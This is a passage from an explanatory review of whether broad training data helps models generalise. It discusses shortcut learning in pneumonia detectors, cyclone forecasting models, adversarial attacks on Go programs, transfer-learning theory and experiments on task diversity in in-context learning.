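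CLIP's failures suggest that broad training data helps mainly by covering more of the cases a model is tested on. CLIP correctly identified only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset, and a simple statistical classifier working on raw pixels did better. Almost nothing in CLIP's training data resembled those digits. According to the CLIP paper, the method relies on the hope that "all data will be effectively in-distribution". A model trained on broad data can still do badly on a test that differs from that data.

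### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, and *shortcut learning* is a model's reliance on such features. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported a clear case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both, and used X-rays from a network of Indiana hospitals only for testing. They scored each model by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

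| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other training hospital than at its own, as expected if narrow training data makes models brittle. But narrow data is only one possible cause. Mount Sinai's X-rays were mostly portable scans of patients too unstable to move, and its cases were labelled positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a moderate drop.

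In the table, the model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test, far better than on either hospital's X-rays alone. This is because 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using anything else in the X-rays, would score 0.861. A classifier could easily apply this rule, because another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of X-rays from these two. That network used clues such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital.

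To check that the models exploited this, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
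| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had learned from. When they were unequal, its score rose at those hospitals and was much lower in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the uneven rates caused the shortcut, but it isn't evidence against narrow data, because a model that sees only one hospital can't improve its score by recognising it. Adding a second source created the shortcut, and equalising the rates removed the benefit of using it.

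Pooling may still have helped. In the first table, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, though the few cases there leave that result uncertain. Training on one hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used different scanners and had different rates of pneumonia, and a classifier could tell their portable X-rays apart perfectly. Some shortcuts would persist however many hospitals were added, because more sources can expose a shortcut only if the misleading feature varies between them. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the condition, and would then miss patients who had not yet been treated.

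### Cyclones missing from the weather record

Researchers can study weather forecasting with unusual precision, because they can delete one kind of event from the training data and keep nearly everything else. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a model from NVIDIA that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast several days. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The researchers trained it on five versions of the record from 1979 to 2015:

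- the full record;
- a version without any global snapshot that contained a major tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5), which removed a quarter of the data;
- a version of that same reduced size that kept all the major cyclones and lost other snapshots at random;
- a version without major cyclones in the western Pacific;
- a version without major cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the models trained on the full or randomly reduced record fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The models trained without major cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for all five days. They made similar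 errors across the 20 storms. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, these models tended to weaken it towards the strengths found in that data.

A record cut at random to the same size did no harm, so the failure clearly came from which data was missing, not how much. Standard scores would not have revealed it, because all three kinds of model forecast ordinary global weather about equally well and predicted cyclone paths with similar accuracy.

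The models trained without major cyclones in one ocean did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, and their forecasts often reached Category 5 pressures. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the model trained without that region's major cyclones did about as well as the one trained on the full record. The western Pacific is a demanding test because it accounted for about half of the cyclones removed from the global version. The North Atlantic accounted for only about 9 per cent, so the model trained without its major cyclones still had plenty of strong storms to learn from.

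FourCastNet can therefore apply what it learns about cyclones in one ocean to another, even though its inputs indirectly reveal the location. The record without major cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help. Sun and colleagues think this is because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and their winds rise sharply as pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and the link between pressure and wind is much looser. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't test it by varying how similar the storms were. If it is right, data from elsewhere helps when it shows the same process, and the range of the data matters less.

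The study covers one model and one kind of weather, but Sun and colleagues report similar behaviour in other models for extreme rain. Those models could forecast extreme rain in a region that had never had it if such rain was common elsewhere. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) describes a related weakness in the Chinese model Pangu-Weather. Between 2020 and 2024, the model predicted cyclone paths better overall than conventional physics-based models, but it did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The rarity of these turns in the training data is a plausible reason, but the comparison did not test this by retraining the model.

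*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on a leading conventional forecast, and the improvement was larger near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Their training data included strong cyclones, so this success is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result. It doesn't show that the models could forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

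### Go programs that learned from themselves

The strongest Go programs learn by playing against themselves. This self-play gives them a practically unlimited supply of games, but always against the same opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program solely to beat it, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

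An attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but lost to human amateurs. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture the group. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The trick also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

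KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, eventually a few tenths of a per cent, from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the result in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo now beat the original attacker, but a retrained one that used a slightly different ring won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added those positions too, but another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched far more deeply before each move. The researchers also found an unrelated trick that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

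Tseng and colleagues then tried a stronger remedy. Over nine rounds they alternately trained an attacker against KataGo and KataGo against the attacker. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker. The final version reliably beat the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, still won 81 per cent of games at a moderate depth of search, though only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as much. The new rings looked much like the old ones to a human player, but KataGo's defence did not carry over reliably.

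Self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, but nobody has shown that it is. Tseng and colleagues ruled out one alternative, the type of neural network, by training a Go program with a different type. It still lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attack. They suggest that playing only against itself may discourage a program from exploring unusual positions. They did not test this directly by training a program from the start against a varied population of opponents. Broadly trained language models also fail under deliberate attack, so more varied opponents might reduce the problem without removing it.

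## What theory says about learning from other tasks

Broader training may help a system that fails on data unlike its training data, but a small amount of the right data might do as well. Learning theorists have found conditions under which data from other domains or tasks is guaranteed to help. Three of their results are relevant to the argument for breadth, and in each the benefit depends on how the other data relates to the target task, so none of them implies that a model should learn from everything.

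### From one domain to another

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers that learn in one domain, the *source*, and then work in another, the *target*. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on other people's email and given to a new user. They proved that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

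where

- *h* is the classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes and comes from a fixed set of available rules;
- ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are its error rates in the source and the target;
- *D*_S and *D*_T are the distributions of inputs in the two domains;
- *d* is the distance between those distributions: find the pair of rules whose rate of disagreement differs most between source and target, and double the difference;
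- λ is the lowest combined error (source error plus target error) of any single rule in the set.

For example, if the source error is 5 per cent, the distance is 0.2 and λ is 4 per cent, the target error is at most 19 per cent.

The proof compares *h* with the rule that achieves λ. The target error of *h* is at most that rule's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. This rate is at most *d*/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on the source, by the definition of *d*, and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. The bound assumes random samples from each domain, and estimating *d* from samples requires a set of rules of limited complexity. The right answers can differ between the domains, because λ accounts for any conflict.

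Adding sources can reduce the distance to the target, but only if they make the training mixture more like the target. When there are several sources, a version of the bound uses the distance between the target and the whole mixture. Suppose the new user's email is half work and half family, one source contains only work email, and another contains only family email. If those two sources are as far apart as possible (a distance of 2), each alone is at distance 1 from the target and adds 0.5 to the bound, which is then no better than a coin toss. An equal mixture of the two matches the target and adds nothing. But if the developer then fills half the training data with something as different as possible from the user's email, the distance goes back up to 1.

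None of this can reduce λ. A review that reads only "It put me to sleep" is praise for a pillow but criticism of a novel, and no rule based only on those words can classify both correctly. Since λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any rule can achieve, a classifier's target error is at least λ minus its source error. If λ is 0.4 and the source error is 0.05, the target error is at least 0.35, however much source data the classifier learned from. The remedy is to give the classifier more information, such as the name of the product, or to train it on labelled examples from the target. Language models usually have such context, so λ is probably small for most text.

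Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and four other product types as sources. They estimated distance by training a classifier to tell source reviews from target reviews. More distant sources led to higher target error, as predicted. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was too loose to predict the size of the error.

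They also calculated when source data stops being useful. For values resembling the review data, the threshold was about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Beyond that number, the best weight for the source data is zero, even with an infinite amount of it, because it introduces a bias that more source data can't remove. This counts against the spillover claim where target data is plentiful. It also fits results on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where specialised models with plenty of relevant text beat GPT-2.

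The bound is hard to apply to large language models. It covers two-class problems, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. A richer set of rules can only lower λ, but it contains more pairs of rules that might expose a difference between the domains, so the distance can only grow. If a network can tell novels from contracts almost perfectly, the distance between them may be close to the maximum, where the bound guarantees nothing. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) point out in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* that this can be far too pessimistic. Two domains may differ greatly in which inputs are common and still both contain enough borderline cases to identify the right rule.

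### Many tasks with features in common

A distance between domains leaves out what many researchers consider the main benefit of varied training, which is that a model can learn features in one task and reuse them in another. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, modelled this directly. In their set-up, every task has two steps. A *representation*, shared by all tasks, turns the input into a small number of features, and a final step specific to the task turns the features into an answer. The learner fits the representation on the training tasks, then keeps it and fits only the final step for a new task. Its error on the new task, beyond that of the best possible rule, is at most about

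$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(H) + t\,C(F)}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(F)}{m}}$$

where

- *H* is the set of possible representations and *F* the set of possible final steps;
- *C* measures the complexity of a set, in simple cases roughly the number of values the learner has to determine;
- *t* is the number of training tasks and *n* the number of examples of each, so *nt* is the total;
- *m* is the number of examples of the new task;
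- ν measures the diversity of the training tasks.

If the training tasks are diverse, learning them takes about *C*(*H*) + *tC*(*F*) examples in total, and learning a new task then takes only about *C*(*F*).

The result assumes that all tasks share one representation, and that the true representation and final steps are among those the learner considers. It also assumes that inputs come from the same distribution in every task, that the learner finds the best fit to its data, and that the functions involved are reasonably smooth and bounded.

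Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, the tasks share 10 features that are each a weighted sum of those numbers, and each task's answer is a weighted sum of the features. The shared representation then has 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 weights, and each task's final step has 10. At about one example per weight, 500 tasks need 10,000 + 500 × 10 = 15,000 examples in total, or 30 per task. A learner trained on one task alone has to find 1,000 weights, one for each input number, so it needs about 1,000 examples.

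| Training | Total examples | Examples per task | Examples for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, each learned alone | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 diverse tasks together | 10,100 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 500 diverse tasks together | 15,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 500 tasks that use the same 2 features | 15,000 | 30 | no guarantee |

These figures follow only the general formula and drop all constants. The theorem that Tripuraneni and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, requires more data. Learning the representation then takes about 100,000 examples, and each training task needs at least about 1,000, as many as it would need alone. The only saving is on the new task, which still needs about 10 examples instead of 1,000.

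The last row of the table shows why having many tasks is not enough. If every training task gives zero weight to eight of the ten features, the data can't determine those eight, because the learner could replace them with anything and fit the data equally well. The training tasks then don't help with a new task that depends on one of the eight, say the seventh, and the learner may have to start again with about 1,000 examples. In the formula, ν is zero, so the bound is infinite. Adding 5,000 more tasks of the same kind would change nothing, but ten tasks that together cover all ten features evenly would be enough.

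If the diversity parameter ν falls to a tenth of its value, the learner needs 100 times as many training examples to keep the first part of the bound the same. So a model may still learn a feature poorly if the corpus includes it only in a few rare tasks.

For language models, the theorem supports only a weak form of the new-task claim. The result applies to fine-tuning with fewer examples, not to zero-shot performance, and the new task must rely on features that the training tasks also used. Web text also breaks the assumption that inputs have the same distribution in every task, since a page of code is very different from a page of a novel. The theorem also assumes that tasks share useful features, but whether cookery and contract law do is an empirical question. GPT-1's success on government reports after training on novels suggests that some distant domains share useful features.

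Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, brought the theory closer to language models by studying in-context learning. They treated a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, as a learning algorithm that makes predictions from examples in the prompt. In their analysis, the extra error on unseen tasks shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, but more examples of each task typically can't remove it. Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound improves with more examples per task only because they assume the tasks are diverse.

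Li and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression tasks. When the number of inputs doubled, the network needed four times as many training tasks to do equally well on new ones. Networks did about equally well even when their parameter counts differed by up to 64 times. Errors were higher on unseen tasks that were unlike every training task. But all the tasks were linear regressions, so these results are evidence only about new examples of a familiar kind of task.

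### What later training can bring out

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which can reward a good answer only if the pretrained model produces one at least occasionally. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, asked when pretraining makes this likely. They define the *coverage profile* as

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

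Here *x* is a prompt and *y* a response drawn from the data distribution π, which can be thought of as everything the corpus's sources might have written. The trained model is π̂, and *N* is a number of attempts. The profile is the share of responses whose probability under the model is at most 1/*N* of their probability in the data, so a low value means good coverage. For example, a proof with probability 1 in 100 in the data and 1 in 100,000 under the model is 1,000 times less likely under the model, so it counts as missing when *N* is 100 but not when *N* is 10,000.

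Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model makes *N* attempts and a scorer keeps the best. Their main theorem is that next-token prediction tends to produce such coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{a>0}\left\{\frac{\log K(a)}{n} + a\right\} + \frac{\log K(c\log N) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

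where *n* is the number of training examples and *c* is a constant. *K*(*a*) is the number of models it takes to approximate every model that training could produce, to within *a* in log-probability, and "inf" means the lowest value over all choices of *a*. The theorem holds for *N* of at least 8. For a set of models with *q* parameters, the bound is roughly *q*/*n*, ignoring logarithms. It assumes that one of the available models matches the data distribution exactly, and that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and later use.

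This theorem compares the model with its corpus, so it can't guarantee anything that the corpus lacks. Chen and colleagues see "little hope" of good coverage on a task unless the corpus covers that task, and they assume that it does. Suppose a response drawn from the data distribution is correct 10 per cent of the time, and the model under-covers 1 per cent of all responses. In the worst case, that 1 per cent consists entirely of correct responses, so the model loses a tenth of them and fails about 10 per cent of the time, even with many attempts. If only one response in a billion were correct, the under-covered 1 per cent could include every correct response, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee.

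The coverage principle is therefore a good argument for broad pretraining, but mainly as a way of covering more tasks. It explains how a few accidental translations in WebText could give a model some ability to translate, which later training could improve. It does not imply that a model can only copy, because the data distribution includes texts that the corpus's sources could have written but didn't. It also sets no firm limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown, and a model that improves during training may learn to produce answers that it almost never gave at the start.

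This result is the closest of the three to how developers train language models, but its assumptions are still idealised. No network matches the distribution of web text exactly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method of counting models is a conservative way to predict generalisation in modern networks. In their experiment on reasoning about graphs, the model's overall fit to the data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. A corpus that gives lower perplexity may therefore not be the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

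### Why more domains can hurt

Theorists give two main reasons for negative transfer. The first is a mismatch between tasks, and the simplest case is a large λ. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (2021) describes a subtler mismatch, in which the learner can infer only weighted sums of the features from the source tasks but needs the features themselves for the target task. Many different sets of features give the same sums, so even with perfect, noise-free source data, the learner can end up with a representation that is ideal for the source tasks but wrong for the target.

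It is hard to predict how much mismatch between tasks will make transfer harmful. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) noted that nobody knew how far apart two domains had to be for harm to occur, or whether distance was the only cause. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) found an exact answer for a pair of very simple classifiers. As the two tasks became more alike, transfer switched sharply from harmful to helpful. With such a sharp switch, a small misjudgement about relevance could make transfer harmful instead of helpful, but the switch may not occur in large networks.

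Mismatch between tasks can make source data less useful even when one rule is best for every task. Hanneke and Kpotufe analysed this case with a *transfer exponent* ρ, which describes how well success on a source carries over to the target. Roughly, *n* source examples are as useful as *n* to the power 1/ρ target examples. At ρ = 2, a million source examples are only as useful as about a thousand target examples. The exponent can change when source and target are swapped, so novels might help a model with contracts more than contracts help it with novels.

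If labels contain little noise, pooling all the datasets is nearly the best strategy. With noisier labels, the best choice may leave some datasets out. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that no method can reliably find that choice from the data alone, but a simple procedure comes close to the best result if it is given a ranking of the datasets by closeness to the target.

Their proof applied only to small datasets, which left open whether more data per task would solve the problem. Hanneke and Xu (2026) showed in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that it would not. But their proof, like the earlier one, requires the number of datasets to grow exponentially with the size of each, and no real corpus has that many domains. Developers also have knowledge that the theorem doesn't allow for, such as that court judgments are more similar to contracts than recipes are.

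The other reason for negative transfer is limited capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to packing a knapsack with the items that offer the most value for their weight. Suppose a share *r* of the training data consists of facts from one domain, the rest is web text, and each fact appears with frequency *p* within its domain. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the total loss by *rp*. Storing one more bit about the web text lowers it by (1 − *r*) times the rate at which loss on web text falls with capacity. As long as the web text offers the larger reduction, an ideal learner puts all its capacity there and learns none of the facts.

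The return on web text diminishes as capacity grows, so a larger model eventually reaches a point where the facts are worth learning. If loss on web text falls as a power law with exponent α, the smallest share at which the model learns the facts is

$$r_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where *M* is the model's capacity. Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.28 for their web data, so doubling the capacity should cut the required share by a factor of about 2.4. The theory fits their experiments reasonably well, since small transformers trained on invented biographies show thresholds of this kind.

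So a new domain can do harm even if it doesn't conflict with the other data, by reducing another domain's share to below the threshold. Limited capacity is also a common explanation for interference between languages in multilingual models. A small model may therefore learn more from a less varied dataset. If a developer halves the number of facts but keeps their total share the same, each fact appears twice as often and the threshold is halved.

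Gu and colleagues, however, assume that the two domains have no information in common, which rules out spillover. Tripuraneni and colleagues likewise presuppose spillover by assuming a shared representation. Real domains probably overlap in part, and neither theory can predict how much. Larger models have more room for unrelated domains, so the balance should shift in favour of breadth as models grow. Only experiments can show where that balance lies for a particular model and mixture.

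## Experiments on small models where diversity can be counted

Nobody can count the tasks in a web corpus, so it is hard to test how many a model needs. Researchers therefore train small models on artificial data. They create every task themselves, so they can change the number of tasks while keeping the amount of data and the size of the model fixed. They can also calculate the best possible answer to each problem and measure how close the model comes to it.

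Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced a design that many of these experiments share. A prompt lists some inputs to a function with their outputs, then gives a new input, and a transformer has to predict its output. This is a controlled version of the house-price list that Amodei gave to an early language model. After training on linear functions, the transformer predicted the outputs of linear functions it had never seen about as well as least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. But the transformer was trained on an unlimited supply of functions, so the experiment could not show how many it needed.

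### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, limited the number. In their experiment, each task is a list of eight numbers, **w**. An input **x** is also a list of eight numbers, and the output is

$$y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 examples of one task. The researchers drew *M* tasks at random and trained a transformer on those tasks alone, with fresh inputs and noise in every prompt. In the main comparison, the model trained on 128 million prompts, whatever the number of tasks. With 64 tasks, it saw each task 2 million times, and with 32,768 tasks, about 3,900 times. They then tested it on new tasks drawn in the same way.

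A model could solve these problems by memorising all *M* tasks and working out which of them the prompt resembles. The best method of this kind takes a weighted average of the memorised tasks:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)^2\right)$$

The better a memorised task fits the examples in the prompt, the more weight it gets. A model could instead ignore the training tasks and calculate the answer from the examples by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

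$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}$$

Here *X* is a table of the inputs in the prompt, **y** is the list of their outputs and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose each task is a single slope, the training tasks are slopes of 1 and 3, and the new task has a slope of 2.5. The prompt gives an output of 2.5 for an input of 1 and 5 for an input of 2. The memorising method puts almost all its weight on the nearer training slope and estimates a slope of 3, while ridge regression estimates 2.38. With more examples, the ridge regression estimate gets closer to 2.5, but the memorising method's estimate stays at 3.

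On the training tasks, no method can beat the memorising one, so a transformer that perfectly minimised its training loss would memorise. The transformer memorised when it was trained on few tasks, but not when it was trained on many.

| Training tasks | What the transformer did | Effect of more data on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | matched the memorising method and did badly on new tasks | closer to memorising |
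| 1,024 to 16,384 | did better on new tasks than the memorising method | further from ridge regression |
| 32,768 or more | did about as well as ridge regression on new tasks | closer to ridge regression |

The *task-diversity threshold* in this experiment lies between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. The model gains some ability on new tasks well below this threshold. However, training on more prompts from the same tasks improves that ability only above the threshold; below it, the extra data reinforces memorisation and makes the model worse at new tasks. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold whether they added data through larger batches or longer training.

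Coverage of the task space alone can't explain this result, because at 32,768 training tasks the memorising method was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The researchers also blurred the memorising method's tasks by whatever amount gave the best results on new ones, and the transformer still did better, so it was not just remembering the training tasks imprecisely.

Several other choices moved the threshold:

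- **Weight decay**, a penalty on large weights, lowered it, but the models then performed worse.
- **Model size** raised it, up to a point. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers or width to that model raised its threshold. Widening the main model made no difference.
- **Longer tasks** raised it moderately, to about 2¹⁵ for lists of 16 numbers and 2¹⁶ for lists of 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with length, so the transformer needed far fewer tasks than it would take to fill that space.

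A larger model may need more varied data before it learns a general method, because it has more room to memorise. This effect of model size does not fit easily with the idea that larger models simply make better use of whatever data they have.

### Why a model would learn the general method

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In their account, the log-odds that a model uses memorised tasks instead of a general method are

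$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta C(D)$$

where *N* is the amount of training, *D* is the number of tasks, Δ*L* is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and Δ*C* is the cost of its extra complexity. Memorising 10 tasks takes little storage, but memorising 30,000 takes a great deal, while the formula for ridge regression stays the same length. So more tasks favour the general method. More training favours memorising, because its advantage in accuracy accumulates.

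After fitting three constants to some of their training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict their transformers' outputs almost exactly. In linear regression, their account explained 97 per cent of the variance on average. Wider networks behaved as if complexity were penalised less, and they memorised more, which is consistent with the effect of model size that Raventós and colleagues found.

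In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how a two-layer transformer memorised and generalised. Its tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. To generalise, the network found earlier occurrences of the current state and averaged what had followed them. To memorise, it used a different circuit, which identified the chain and retrieved its stored probabilities. The network began to use the general method when trained on about 94 chains.

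Gibson and colleagues attribute this threshold to a race between the two circuits, and they tested this by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the number of chains needed. Telling the network which chain it was seeing sped up memorisation and raised the number about tenfold. This is good evidence that learning speed matters as well as available storage. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, also found that small transformers represent familiar and new tasks in largely separate ways.

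Researchers disagree about whether a model above the diversity threshold keeps its general method indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model four times as long and found the same threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues measured models' distance from both the memorising and general methods, and found that even highly diverse training moved models towards memorising faster than towards the general method. They say this refutes the idea that the general method persists. But many of their high-diversity models still generalised when training ended, so the eventual switch to memorising is an extrapolation.

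In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains learned the general method and later lost it. The delay before this loss grew so quickly with the number of chains that the researchers expect no loss above about 7,000. The evidence therefore supports a threshold that depends partly on how long training lasts. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a compatible result mathematically, in which error on new tasks rises during training if the model is trained on few tasks and falls steadily if it is trained on many.

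### Many similar tasks are not enough

Raventós and colleagues tested their models on new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, kept some kinds of task out of training. Each task is a vector of ten numbers scaled to length 1, which makes it a point on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained transformers only on tasks from a cap around one pole. The angle from the pole to the cap's edge ranged from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere. They then tested the models on tasks from all over the sphere, including near the opposite pole.

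Models trained on narrow caps did well on new tasks inside the cap and failed outside it. Once the cap's half-angle passed about 120°, the models did about equally well over the whole sphere. With noise in the outputs, this change happened at about 135°.

A shortage of tasks can't explain the failures, because every prompt in this experiment used a freshly drawn task, and even the model with the narrowest cap saw over 7 million. More tasks from a narrow cap only strengthen the evidence that the answer always lies in the cap. The best possible method for those tasks never gives an answer outside it, so a model that learns its training data well will fail on tasks from outside the cap. The task-diversity theorem implies something similar for tasks that all depend on the same features.

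In a further experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the width of the cap and the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks did badly on new tasks both inside and outside the cap. Models trained on many similar tasks did well only inside it. Models trained on many varied tasks did well everywhere, and a wider cap reduced the number of tasks required.

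Narrow training did have an advantage when prompts were short. Least squares needs ten examples to determine ten unknown numbers, but a model trained on a narrow cap has already learned roughly where the answer lies, so it beat least squares on tasks from its own range. The advantage disappeared as the prompt got longer, and the model with the 15° cap eventually did worse than least squares. Narrow training is thus most useful when the user can supply little information and the task is within the training range.

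The 120° result is less impressive than it sounds, because a cap of that width covers three-quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94 per cent of a ten-dimensional one, so the models had to extrapolate to only a small part of the space. The missing tasks are also just training tasks with every sign reversed. However, models trained on narrow caps failed at such reversals, and the threshold stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where the missing part is larger, and when the researchers changed the number of layers from ten to two or three. For small nonlinear networks, the threshold was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the tasks, so the 120° figure does not apply generally.

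### No transfer to new kinds of function

The tasks on Goddard and colleagues' sphere were all linear functions. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves, then tested whether it could handle a third family of function, the sum of a line and a wave. It made good predictions when given examples from either of the original families, but its predictions for the sums were erratic unless the line or the wave dominated. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range, although it handled some that were rare in its training data.

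In another test, the researchers mixed linear functions that used all 20 input numbers with functions that used only two. The resulting model did nearly as well on each family as a specialist trained on that family alone. This favours broad training but doesn't support the spillover claim, because the mixed-data model did not beat the specialists. The smallest model they tried, with 0.2 million parameters, was worse at choosing between families, so broad training may hurt performance more when a model has little capacity.

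Other studies have found similar limits:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that a transformer facing a new kind of function tends to use whichever function from its training fits the prompt best.
- Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, dispute that transformers learn least squares at all. According to Goddard and colleagues, their models failed on tasks at right angles to every training task.
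- *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer was brittle when the outputs came from an unfamiliar distribution, whereas a standard numerical method would not be.

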